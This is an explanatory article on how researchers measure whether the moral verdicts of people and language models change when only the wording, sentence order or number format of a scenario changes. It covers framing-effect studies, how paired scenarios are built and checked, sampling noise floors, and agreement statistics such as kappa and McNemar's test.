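# Do moral judgments stay the same when only wording, order or number format changes?

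## What is measured when only the surface of a moral scenario changes?

Structural consistency measures how steady moral judgments are when the wording of a case changes but its facts stay the same. A researcher writes two versions of a case, asks for a moral verdict on each, and records whether the verdicts match. The respondents may be people or language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

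Suppose a company is short of money, and a manager must recommend either dismissing part of the manufacturing division or keeping everyone on. Two versions of the scenario differ only in whether the people at risk are called "50 employees" or "fifty staff members". If the manager recommends layoffs both times, her verdict does not depend on that wording. It may rest on the facts or on a habit of always recommending layoffs, since her answers would be the same either way. If she recommends dismissing the 50 employees but keeping the fifty staff members, the facts cannot explain the difference. Either the wording moved her or she was so undecided that she might have changed her answer on rereading the same text.

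The two phrases come from Westover (2026), *The Context Sensitivity Paradox*, a February 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It compares 300 organizational leaders with three language models on workplace dilemmas. It defines structural consistency as the proportion of identical decisions across pairs of scenarios that differ only in irrelevant features. Each human participant judged four such pairs, so someone who gave matching decisions on three of them scored 0.75. The human average was about 0.85, but the study has problems, and its definition is more useful than this figure. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, which equals one minus structural consistency.

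### Which changes count as surface

Everything depends on which features go on the list of irrelevant ones. Here are three edits to the layoff case that look alike on the page and have quite different standing:

- **"50 employees" becomes "500 employees".** Ten times as many people lose their jobs. The number of people harmed is a clearly relevant feature, and so are the probability of the harm, its severity and what the law requires. A changed verdict needs no excuse here.
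- **"50 employees" becomes "Maria Rodriguez and 49 colleagues".** The number is the same, but one of the fifty now has a name. Whether that should matter is an old dispute, which makes it a contested feature. Others are whether the manager will "implement layoffs" or "allow position eliminations", and whether the effects arrive this quarter or over the next five years.
- **"50 employees" becomes "fifty staff members".** This is a surface feature: it belongs to the text and leaves the facts and stakes of the case alone. Reordering the sentences, where the order carries no information, is another.

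In practice the categories overlap. In *The Context Sensitivity Paradox*, the most detailed version of the edit that names the worker also makes her, Maria Rodriguez, a twelve-year employee and a single mother of three. Those are extra facts about who gets hurt, so a manager who changes her verdict may be responding to the children rather than the name.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. They separated surface edits to the posts from shifts in point of view and from persuasion cues, such as casting someone as the victim. Only the surface edits test structural consistency, because a respondent may have a reason to judge differently when the apparent victim changes.

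### Why rival moral theories agree about surface pairs

Moral philosophers disagree about whether a judgment should depend on features such as whether a person is named or whether a harm is caused or allowed. Principlists hold that moral reasoning means applying general principles, which bind regardless of who is affected or how someone describes the situation. By that standard, a manager who spares Maria Rodriguez and her colleagues but dismisses fifty anonymous workers has failed to treat like cases alike, and a manager who minds causing a harm more than allowing the same harm has an omission bias. Particularists reply that nobody can separate the morally relevant features of a case from its context in advance. Responding to a named person may be a way of paying her proper attention, and causing a harm may involve the manager's agency in a way that allowing it does not. *The Context Sensitivity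 Paradox* rightly argues that measuring how many people react to a name can't settle whether they should.

Principlists and their opponents disagree about something that is absent from a surface pair, which is two versions of a scenario that differ only in wording, order or number format. For principlists, a principle applies to the facts of a case, and both versions have the same facts, so applying the principle correctly gives the same answer both times.

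Particularists reach the same conclusion without appealing to fixed principles. They hold that verdicts should depend on the particulars of the case, and whether a writer uses "50" or "fifty" is not one of those particulars. The same people work in the same division and lose the same wages either way. Both sides rely on supervenience, the premise that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. Particularists typically deny that a feature must count the same way in every case, but this is compatible with supervenience.

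This agreement depends on two conditions. First, the two versions must differ only on the surface, and a particularist will be quicker than most to object that "staff" suggests people in offices and "employees" does not. Second, the case must not be a tie. Someone who thinks both options are permissible, and has to pick one, can pick differently the second time without contradicting herself. Westover's scenarios deliberately have no obviously correct answer, which makes such ties more likely.

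### Equivalent descriptions, equal choices

The requirement that equivalent descriptions receive the same verdict is well known in the theory of rational choice. Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, called it extensionality, a term from logic. A person's choice should depend on the options she has, not on how they are described. In his example, a consumer's income doubles along with every price. Every number in her budget changes, but she can afford the same goods as before, and economists treat it as an axiom that she buys the same ones.

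Arrow was drawing on the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they held that a rational preference should not reverse when the frame, or the way a problem presents its options, changes. They later named this requirement invariance. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) states it in the form most useful for building surface pairs, because it includes a test. If people recognize two versions as equivalent when they see them together, they should give the same answer when they see them separately. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ranked four assumptions of the standard theory of rational choice by how compelling they are as norms. They placed invariance first and reported that everyone had accepted it, while many theorists had challenged the lowest-ranked assumption.

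People's moral judgments can change when only the wording changes. In the best-known demonstration, Kahneman and Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the certain outcome read "200 people will be saved", 72% of respondents chose it. When it read "400 people will die", 22% of a second group chose it. Respondents who answered both versions and saw that their answers conflicted were typically puzzled, and they still wanted to give both answers after rereading the problems.

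Surface pairs can't be assumed to show that same fifty-point gap, because switching between "saved" and "die" changes much more than swapping in a synonym does. It leads the reader to count outcomes from a different starting point, as gains in one case and losses in the other. Tversky and Kahneman give a reason to expect smaller effects from light edits. Listeners quickly and effortlessly turn a sentence into an abstract form that no longer separates, for example, the active voice from the passive, but they do not automatically turn the options in a decision into a common form. The difference between "50" and "fifty" therefore seems likely to disappear in ordinary comprehension. The effect of sentence order is less clear, since a reader meets some facts before others and may start leaning toward a judgment early.

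### Consistency, repetition, consensus and correctness

Psychometrics, the theory of educational and psychological testing, uses a similar design for a practical reason. Pupils who take the same test twice remember their answers, so testers write two alternate forms meant to measure the same thing at the same difficulty. Traub and Rowley's *Understanding Reliability* (1991) examines the scores of 199 eighth-grade students on two such mathematics tests, each with thirty questions. Many students scored similarly on both, but one went from 5 to 16 and another from 27 to 16. If the two tests measure the same achievement, such large differences are errors of measurement.

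A surface pair is like two alternate forms of a one-question test. The two layoff texts match more closely than testers normally attempt because they describe the same layoff, whereas two forms of a mathematics test contain different problems.

Testers also learned to distinguish several things that were all called reliability. Cronbach (1947), in *Test "Reliability"*, separated a coefficient of stability, obtained by giving the identical test again, from a coefficient of equivalence, obtained by comparing two equivalent tests at the same moment. He warned against using one to estimate the other. Repeat agreement, meaning how often a respondent gives the same verdict when asked about an identical text twice, measures stability. Structural consistency measures equivalence, although instability also affects it if time passes between the two readings. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in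 Educational Measurement*, add that no definition of a replication is correct for all purposes, so the investigator has to decide which conditions may vary between administrations. A researcher who measures structural consistency lets synonyms, sentence order and number format vary while keeping the facts fixed.

Structural consistency is separate from agreement between respondents. Suppose a hundred managers judge the layoff, and fifty recommend it in both versions while the other fifty oppose it in both. The group is evenly split, but every manager has a structural consistency of 1. If all hundred instead recommend dismissing the "50 employees" but keeping the "fifty staff members", every manager scores 0, although the group is unanimous on each version.

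A high score also doesn't make the verdicts right. The manager who recommends layoffs whatever she reads is perfectly consistent, and so is a program that prints "Option A" in reply to everything. In test theory, a person's "true score" is the average they would get over many imagined retests. Traub and Rowley point out that a pupil who is good at taking tests can have a high true score that overstates what she knows. More generally, Lee and Harris say that bias can lower validity, roughly how well a score reflects what the tester wants to measure, without affecting reliability. A respondent with a settled prejudice may therefore do very well on surface pairs.

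### Why the same model can answer the same text differently

With language models, the effect of rewording a scenario must be separated from the effect of repeating it, because chance is part of how they produce an answer. A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The same model can therefore recommend the layoff now and oppose it a minute later, even though neither the text nor the model has changed.

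A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the gaps between scores, so that the leading token nearly always wins. A high temperature flattens them.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the whole verdict comes down to one token, "A" for the layoff or "B" against it, and that A's score is higher by 1. At temperature 1 the model picks A 73% of the time, at 0.7 it does so 81% of the time, and at 0.3 about 97%. Two independent runs on the identical text agree when both produce A or both produce B. That happens in 61% of cases at temperature 1, 69% at 0.7 and 93% at 0.3. (Real replies are messier, since a model often writes out some reasoning first and chance enters at every word of it.)

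At temperature 1, then, this model would change its verdict on 39% of surface pairs even if "50 employees" and "fifty staff members" had the same effect on it. That 39% is its noise floor, the rate at which its verdicts differ when the text is unchanged. A flip rate of 39% would therefore be no evidence that wording mattered. Given enough pairs, a rate of 50% would be evidence, but of a much smaller effect than a reader would infer from the 50% alone.

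*The Context Sensitivity Paradox* reports that models' structural consistency falls from 0.92 at temperature 0.3 to 0.82 at temperature 1.0, so any score for a model has to come with the temperature setting.

People's answers also have a noise floor, the rate at which they change when the question stays the same, but it is harder to measure. Cronbach observed that a physicist measuring a rod can assume that its length stays the same and that one measurement does not affect the next, while a psychologist can assume neither about a person. A language model in a fresh conversation is closer to the rod, provided that the company serving it does not change its parameters between runs and the system carries no memory from one conversation to another. A researcher can then give it the identical text a hundred times and count how often its answers disagree. The manager who has just read about 50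 employees will remember them when she reads about fifty staff members, and she may repeat her first answer simply because she noticed the similarity.

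## How are the paired scenarios built, and how do researchers check that they mean the same?

A surface pair starts from one base case, a short description of a situation that ends in two options. *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* used fifteen workplace dilemmas as base cases, three in each of five moral areas such as fairness and honesty. Twelve managers and ethics consultants helped identify common dilemmas, and a pilot with 25 people tested the drafts for clarity, realism and comparable difficulty.

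The next step is to list the facts that every version must keep. In *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* these are the clearly relevant features, such as the number of people harmed. For a layoff, a more concrete list is better: how many people lose their jobs, whether that is certain, who decides, and what happens if the manager chooses the other option. Readers can also check the finished pairs by answering these questions for each text. This makes them read closely, whereas they may agree that two texts mean the same after only a glance.

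### From one layoff to eight versions

Here is a base case short enough to work through:

> A company is losing money. The manufacturing division has 50 workers. The cash reserves will run out next spring. The manager must recommend either dismissing the whole division or keeping everyone on.

In a scenario, "company" can become "firm", the second and third sentences can swap places, and "50" can become "fifty". Each of these three surface changes can be made or not, so combining them in every possible way (crossing them) gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions.

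| Version | Noun | Which comes first | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | company | workers | 50 |
| 2 | company | workers | fifty |
| 3 | company | cash | 50 |
| 4 | company | cash | fifty |
| 5 | firm | workers | 50 |
| 6 | firm | workers | fifty |
| 7 | firm | cash | 50 |
| 8 | firm | cash | fifty |

Each of the eight versions differs from three others in only one feature. This gives twelve single-feature pairs, since 8 × 3 = 24 counts every pair twice. Four of them change only the number format (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8), four change only the noun, and four change only the order. The other sixteen of the 28 possible pairs change two or three features at once.

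If a scenario has $k$ features that can each be written in two ways, it has $2^k$ versions and $k \cdot 2^{k-1}$ pairs that differ in only one feature. Five features give 32 versions and 80 pairs. A person reading 32 nearly identical layoff scenarios would be influenced by the earlier ones, but a researcher can give each one to a language model in a new conversation.

Researchers cross the changes because one may matter only in combination with another. Suppose a manager changes her verdict when the number is written as "fifty", but only if the cash sentence comes first. Her verdict then differs within pairs 3–4 and 7–8 but not within 1–2 and 5–6, and a researcher who had written only versions 1 and 2 would conclude that number format makes no difference.

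The pair "50 employees" and "fifty staff members" in *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* changes both the noun and the number format. If a verdict flips, researchers can't tell which change caused it unless they also test "fifty employees" and "50 staff members". The preprint does use every combination of its four contested features, which have two levels each, so the fifteen base cases become 15 × 16 = 240 scenarios. Surface changes are tested separately, with four extra pairs for each person and ten surface variants of each scenario for the models.

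### Writing variants by hand, by model or by template

Researchers who write variants by hand can control every word, but because they know what they meant, they read that meaning into both versions and overlook unintended changes. They usually have raters who had no part in the writing check the variants. This works best if the raters answer the list of factual questions for each version separately before comparing the two side by side.

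Raters also miss unintended changes. Two reviewers audited 100 model-edited Reddit dilemmas for van Nuenen and Sachdeva. One flagged unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, and their agreement rate implies that only one dilemma was on both lists.

A language model can write thousands of paraphrases, but it tends to make changes it wasn't asked for, such as dropping a qualification, softening a verb or rearranging a whole sentence when the task was to replace one word. Researchers often filter the results with a similarity score. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on a measure called ParaScore. Such thresholds remove off-topic paraphrases but are less reliable at catching small edits that greatly change the meaning. Changing "50" to "500" adds one character and may barely affect the score. ParaScore also rewards different wording,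 which suits a varied set of paraphrases but not a pair that should differ in one feature.

A stricter test is whether each text entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too. If so, they state the same facts. A person can check this by trying to imagine a situation that fits one text but not the other, and some programs can classify whether one sentence follows from another. A researcher runs such a program in both directions because a paraphrase that drops a fact still follows from the original, but the original doesn't follow from the paraphrase. These programs make mistakes, though, and a long scenario has more places for them to go wrong than a single sentence.

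Templates avoid drift because the researcher writes a fixed text with slots, such as one for "50" or "fifty", and a program changes only what goes in the slots. The typical problem with templates is awkward text. A synonym that works in one scenario can fail in another ("firm" can replace "company" in the layoff case, but not where an employee enjoys her colleagues' company), and a mistake in the template recurs in every case built from it. To check for awkwardness, researchers ask readers who see only one version to rate how much it sounds like something a person would write. Similar ratings for the two versions matter more than high ones, because an odd phrase in only one of them may draw attention to whatever it describes.

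### Surface changes that alter the facts

*The Context Sensitivity Paradox* lists "will lose jobs" and "will be laid off" as a surface variation. The two phrases fail the entailment test. Everyone who is laid off loses a job, at least for a time, but people also lose jobs because they stole or because the factory burned down. "Laid off" adds that an employer decided to cut jobs, and it usually implies that the workers did nothing wrong.

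How much this matters depends on the rest of the scenario. If readers already know that the manager is choosing whether to dismiss the division, "laid off" adds nothing new. In a dilemma about recalling a dangerous product, where job losses are a side effect, the same phrase introduces a decision for which someone can be blamed. Researchers therefore need to check a pair of synonyms in each scenario that uses it.

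Moving a sentence can change the facts readers take from a scenario, even when the words stay the same. In "Dana supervises Priya. Priya missed the inspection. She has worked here for ten years," most readers will take the ten years to be Priya's. If the last sentence moves to the middle, they become Dana's, and Priya loses a point in her favor. Order can also suggest a cause. "The workers complained about safety. The company announced layoffs" sounds like retaliation, while the reverse order sounds like workers responding to bad news. Repeating names and giving dates prevents most of these problems. It also helps to move only sentences that do not explain each other, though these can be hard to identify. In the eight-version example, a reader might take the cash sentence as the reason for whatever comes next.

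Some studies use "surface" more broadly, to include small changes in content. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits remove a sentence, change a supposedly trivial detail or add an irrelevant one. They told the editing model to leave the moral conflict alone, but all three edits change what the reader knows. In one dilemma about body image, the model removed the sentence that gave the narrator's height and weight, and at least three of the four models judging the case changed their verdict. Someone deciding whether a remark about a person's body was cruel could reasonably want that information. Adding that the weather was unusually warm is much less likely to matter. It is useful to test whether a verdict survives such edits, but a changed verdict doesn't show that the respondent judged the same facts differently.

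### What a choice of words reveals

Two texts can pass the entailment test and still give the reader different information. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, distinguish logical equivalence, where each statement entails the other, from information equivalence. A listener learns both what a statement asserts and that the speaker chose to put it that way. Two descriptions are information equivalent only if the speaker's choice of wording gives the listener no further information relevant to her decision.

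They show with elementary probability why the choice can be a clue. Let $C$ be some background fact that matters to the decision, and suppose that speakers choose between wordings $A$ and $B$. If they use $A$ more often when $C$ is true than when it is false, then hearing $A$ makes $C$ more likely than hearing $B$ does:

$$P(A \mid C) > P(A \mid \text{not } C) \;\Rightarrow\; P(C \mid A) > P(C \mid B)$$

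For example, suppose journalists report on 100 job cuts that the company could have avoided and 100 that it could not. They use "laid off" for 60 of the avoidable cuts and 20 of the unavoidable ones, and "lost their jobs" for the rest. Avoidable cuts then account for 60 of the 80 "laid off" reports (75%), but only 40 of the 120 "lost their jobs" reports (33%). A reader who has picked up on this pattern has a reason to judge the company more harshly when she reads "laid off", even if the two wordings describe the same event.

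Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers have such habits. Their participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they expected.

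Listeners responded to the same habit. The experimenters asked people to pour water from a full glass into an empty one and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started out full. Follow-up questionnaires indicated that participants did not know what the experiment was about, so they were probably not analyzing the phrase.

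People can also use wording to signal a recommendation. In another experiment, participants read about either a brilliant or an incompetent research team and then described it to a supervisor. Both teams had the same rate of successful projects, but participants were much more likely to describe the brilliant team by its success rate and the incompetent team by its failure rate. A supervisor who thinks better of a team described by its success rate may therefore be reasoning sensibly. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same explanation for why people prefer beef labeled "75% lean" to beef labeled "25% fat", which is that people infer from the first label that beef is usually less lean than this.

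This weakens Kahneman and Tversky's side-by-side test of equivalence. Anyone can see that a half-full glass and a half-empty one hold the same amount of water, but each phrase can still suggest something different to a person who hears only one.

How widely the argument applies is uncertain. The evidence is strong for proportions that speakers can describe in either of two ways, such as a success rate or a failure rate. For the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie had only preliminary results. Of the participants who preferred the certain option, 81% described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. That suggests the wording reveals something about the speaker's preference, but they wrote that they did not know whether this effect was important. A speaker's choice between "50" and "fifty" seems much less likely to reveal her opinion of a layoff,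 since it usually follows house style.

### Does "200" mean exactly 200?

Numbers also make it harder to match the meaning of two versions, because readers don't always take them as exact. In the disease problem, 600 people are at risk, so researchers treat "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" as the same outcome. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that this works only if readers take both numbers to be exact. Linguists accept that a number can also mean "at least", "at most" or "about".

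In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked how they had understood the number in the certain option. Sixty-four percent said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". If the numbers mean "at least", the descriptions "200 saved" and "400 deaths" are not equivalent. More people might survive under the first and more might die under the second, so it makes sense to like the first and avoid the second. Mandel found the framing effect only among people who read the numbers this way.

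He then completed the certain option so that it mentioned both the 200 people who would be saved and the 400 who would not. The share of "at least" readings fell to 24%, and the frame no longer affected people's choices.

Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) disputed part of this account in a blog post, *Exactly*. Mandel had also tried adding the word "exactly" to the original disease problem. The gap between the two frames shrank from 32 percentage points (58% against 26% choosing the certain option) to 16 (59% against 43%), but a reduction of that size could easily have been chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition, compared with about 38 in Mandel's study, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. A colleague who used the word in his yearly classroom version had also found a strong effect, with 63% against 25% in the two most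 recent years.

"At least" readings therefore probably do not explain the whole framing effect. The replication does not contradict Mandel's other finding, that many people report reading a plain number as a minimum. It also did not test his fuller wording, which made the numbers exact but also weakened the contrast between the frames by telling both groups about the survivors and the dead.

How readers interpret a number depends on the text around it, which complicates building surface pairs. When Mandel explained that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% of readers took "200 saved" to mean at most 200. Rewording or moving the sentence that explains a number could therefore change the number's meaning while its digits stay the same. The safest approach is to state what happens to everyone, as in "50 of the 200 workers will lose their jobs and the other 150 will keep them," which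 leaves little room to read "50" as "at least 50."

### Does "will" mean that something is certain?

Moral dilemmas normally state that an action "will" have some result, and researchers assume that readers accept this as certain. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* by giving 84 people eighteen dilemmas about killing one person to save five. After each choice, participants estimated how likely the five were to survive and the one was to die if the agent acted, and how likely the five were to die and the one was to survive if the agent did not.

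Most participants did not think the outcomes were as certain as the text said. They were 100% certain that the sacrifice would save the five in only 14% of cases, and that the one person would die in 38% of cases. Their average estimate of the chance that the five would survive also varied with the story, from 84% when the agent diverted a train to 69% when he pushed someone off a footbridge, although both texts used the word "will". People who thought the five were likelier to die without the sacrifice were more willing to endorse it.

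In a second study, 138 people read that the individual "will die" and the five "will survive", while another 134 read the same outcomes worded as a "100% chance". The second group endorsed the killing more often in all seven dilemmas for which the paper gives percentages, by 4 to 14 points. In the burning-building dilemma, 53% of the first group and 67% of the second endorsed it.

Shou and colleagues think the wording changed what people believed would happen. This is the natural explanation, but they did not test it directly. Their first study asked about beliefs but used only "will", and their second compared the two wordings without asking about beliefs. They mention another possibility, that percentages put people in a more calculating frame of mind. In the example they print, the texts also differed in a way unrelated to probability, because "the individual will die" became "100% chance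 of one death", which replaces a person with a count. Asking both groups how likely they thought the outcomes were would have helped to separate these explanations.

Whatever the cause, a researcher could easily have treated the difference between "will" and "100%" as a surface change, and the shift in verdicts would then have looked like moral inconsistency.

### What careful checks can and cannot exclude

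Researchers can still bring the two versions of a surface pair closer in meaning if they avoid verbs that assign responsibility, say what happens to everyone in the scenario, and put a figure next to any word about probability, as Shou and colleagues recommend. After respondents give a verdict, researchers can also ask them how many people they thought would lose their jobs, how certain that was, and who had decided it. If the answers differ between versions, the pair has failed, even if raters judged the versions equivalent.

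Researchers can test for leaks more directly with the design of the die experiment. They would give writers the full facts, vary something relevant, such as whether the company could have avoided the cuts, and let the writers choose between the two wordings. Readers can learn something from the wording if the writers' choices follow the facts, but they can infer less if the writers choose "company" and "firm" equally often in both situations.

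These checks reduce the number of faulty pairs but do not eliminate them. If 3% of the pairs in a large collection are faulty, a random sample of 100 still has about a 5% chance of containing none, so finding no faulty pairs in a sample does not prove that the collection has none. This matters most when flip rates are low, because a few faulty pairs could then account for much of the total number of flips. Averages can also hide differences between readers. For example, "firm" may be neutral to most people but suggest lawyers to someone who works for them.

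Raters can report only what a phrase suggests to people. A language model learned from text in which "laid off" and "lost their jobs" appear in different contexts, so it may have picked up associations that no rater would think of. Researchers can ask the model the same factual questions about each version. If its answers match but its verdict still changes more often than it does when identical text is repeated, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation and the wording itself is the most likely one.

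## How is agreement across pairs turned into a score?

The simplest score is a count of matching verdicts. Suppose three managers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each judge 100 layoff scenarios, once with "50 employees" and once with "fifty staff members". Each gives the same verdict to both versions of 90 scenarios, so each has an agreement rate of 0.90 and a flip rate of 0.10. Their answers are nevertheless quite different:

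| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in both versions | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| Jobs kept in both versions | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Layoffs only for "50 employees" | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Layoffs only for "fifty staff members" | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Agreement rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| McNemar's test, p-value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

### Kappa and the respondent with a favorite answer

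Ben recommends layoffs in 95 of the 100 scenarios in each version. Two lists of answers that are both 95% layoffs would match most of the time even if they had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated lists with the same overall shares would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For Ben, $p_e$ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. His actual agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so his kappa is −0.05. Ana recommends layoffs half the time, so her $p_e$ is 0.50 and her kappa is 0.80. Kappa would be undefined for a manager who recommended layoffs every time, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

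Statisticians have long known about this result, mostly from studies of doctors who classify the same patients. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through several cases, including one with high agreement and a negative kappa. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem arises either when one outcome is very common or when a rater tends to choose it. Ben's kappa can't show whether nearly all of his scenarios called for layoffs or whether he would recommend layoffs whatever he read. It also doesn't show that wording affected him more than Ana, since each changed their verdict ten times.

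*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes a deeper objection to kappa, which is that its correction treats raters as if they always guess, and few raters do. Other indices model chance differently. One of them, Gwet's AC1, is about 0.89 for Ben and 0.80 for Ana, which reverses their order. A researcher therefore does best to report the plain agreement rate along with how often the respondent gave each verdict. Kappa is a useful addition when a respondent may not be distinguishing between scenarios.

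Kappa also helps when studies use different numbers of verdicts, because fewer options make chance matches more likely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort free-form replies from language models into five categories of blame. The two agreed on 66.1% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.57. When the researchers merged the categories into two (the narrator is at fault or is not), agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance rose from about 21% to 53%, so part of the rise in raw agreement came from having fewer categories.

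### Flips that mostly run one way

Cleo has the same agreement rate as Ana and almost the same kappa, but nine of Cleo's ten flips go in one direction, while Ana's split 5–5. McNemar's test detects this kind of imbalance by ignoring the matching pairs and checking whether the flips split about as evenly as coin tosses would. Ten fair coin tosses split 9–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 22/1,024, so Cleo's p-value is 0.02.

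If $b$ pairs flip one way and $c$ the other, the usual approximation for larger samples compares $(|b-c|-1)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-squared distribution. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations of language models, uses the exact coin-toss calculation for fewer than 25 flips and the approximation otherwise. Cochran's Q test extends this test to yes-or-no verdicts on three or more versions.

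A p-value doesn't give the size of an effect. For that, some researchers use Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together, from 0 to 1. To calculate it, the researcher counts each verdict under each version, computes the ordinary chi-squared statistic $\chi^2$ for the resulting table, and takes

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\; c-1)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $r$ and $c$ are now the numbers of rows and columns. Cleo recommended layoffs 54 times for "50 employees" and 46 times for "fifty staff members", which gives a V of 0.08. V has the advantage of working for any number of verdicts, but it ignores the pairing. The chi-squared test behind Cleo's figure has a p-value of about 0.26, far from the 0.02 that McNemar's test finds in the same answers. There is also a trap in how the researcher lays out the table. If the rows are verdicts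 on one version and the columns are verdicts on the other, V measures how well one answer predicts the other, and a respondent who reversed her verdict on every pair would score a perfect 1.

McNemar's test and Cramér's V (with versions as rows) both compare totals, so answers that flip in opposite directions cancel out. The phrase "fifty staff members" may have made Ana harsher in five scenarios and gentler in five others, or she may have been undecided about all ten. To tell which, the researcher also needs to know how often her answers would have changed if the text had stayed the same.

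### Deriving the noise floor

Let a respondent recommend layoffs with probability $p_1$ on reading the first version and $p_2$ on reading the second, and let the two answers be independent. Her verdicts match if she recommends layoffs both times or neither time, so the expected agreement is

$$A = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If she reads the first version twice instead, both probabilities are $p_1$, and her repeat agreement is $R_1 = p_1^2 + (1-p_1)^2$. For the second version it is $R_2 = p_2^2 + (1-p_2)^2$. Subtracting the agreement across versions from the average repeat agreement leaves two squares:

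$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} - A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_1-p_2)^2 + \big((1-p_1)-(1-p_2)\big)^2\right] = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

The two squares are equal, because a respondent who becomes ten percentage points less likely to recommend layoffs becomes ten percentage points more likely to oppose them. The noise floor is one minus the average repeat agreement, so the flip rate exceeds the noise floor by exactly the square of the shift in probability.

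Because the shift is squared, small shifts barely change the flip rate. If $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.8$, repeats of the first version agree 82% of the time and repeats of the second 68%, for an average of 75%. The two versions agree with each other 74% of the time. The ten-point shift therefore raises the flip rate only from the noise floor of 25% to 26%. Even the largest shift that Shou and colleagues found in their individual dilemmas, 14 points when "will" became "100% chance", would add only about two points to a flip rate.

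By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between flip rates of 25% and 26% requires about 30,000 pairs of each kind. Detecting the difference between 90% and 80% directly takes about 200 answers to each version. Researchers should therefore always report the mean shift, which is the average of $p_1 - p_2$ across scenarios, next to the flip rate.

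The mean shift isn't enough by itself either, because a wording that raises the probability in some scenarios and lowers it in others can have a mean shift of zero. Across a set of scenarios, the excess of flips over the noise floor equals the square of the mean shift plus the variance of the shifts. If the excess is four percentage points and the mean shift is ten, the mean shift accounts for one of the four points (0.10² = 0.01) and variation between scenarios accounts for the other three.

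All this assumes independent answers, which a language model can give in new conversations but a person who remembers her first answer may not.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting a model's temperature to zero to remove the noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, a model always gives its more likely verdict. A model that recommends layoffs with probability 0.52 for one wording and 0.48 for the other has barely reacted to the change, but its verdict would flip every time at temperature zero. When the verdict is a single token and the developer discloses token probabilities, Miller recommends using those probabilities, which give $p_1$ and $p_2$ directly, without sampling noise.

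Published noise floors aren't always comparable with the flip rates next to them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which they describe as largely within a noise floor that averages 8.3% over their four models. That floor is the share of dilemmas on which three runs of the unedited text failed to agree unanimously. The flip rate, however, compares a single run of the edited text with the majority verdict of those three runs. Where only two verdicts are in play, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, three runs fail to be unanimous with probability $3p(1-p)$, while a fresh run of the same text departs from the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often. The comparable floor is therefore somewhere around 2.8% to 5.5%, and the edits probably did change some verdicts. (As these edits also altered small details, the extra flips need not be reactions to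 wording alone.)

### Ten versions, several scores

When a model judges ten surface versions of one scenario, a researcher can score the result by modal share, the proportion of versions that received the most common verdict. If nine verdicts are identical, modal share is 0.90. She can instead use pairwise agreement, the proportion of the 45 possible pairs of versions whose verdicts match. The nine identical verdicts form 36 matching pairs, and the tenth matches none of them, so pairwise agreement is 36/45 = 0.80.

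| Split of ten verdicts | Modal share | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 8–2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

A stricter rule would count a scenario as consistent only if all its verdicts agree. It would give 1 to the first row and 0 to all the others. When there are two possible verdicts, modal share cannot fall below 0.50, so a modal share of 0.60 is close to the worst possible score.

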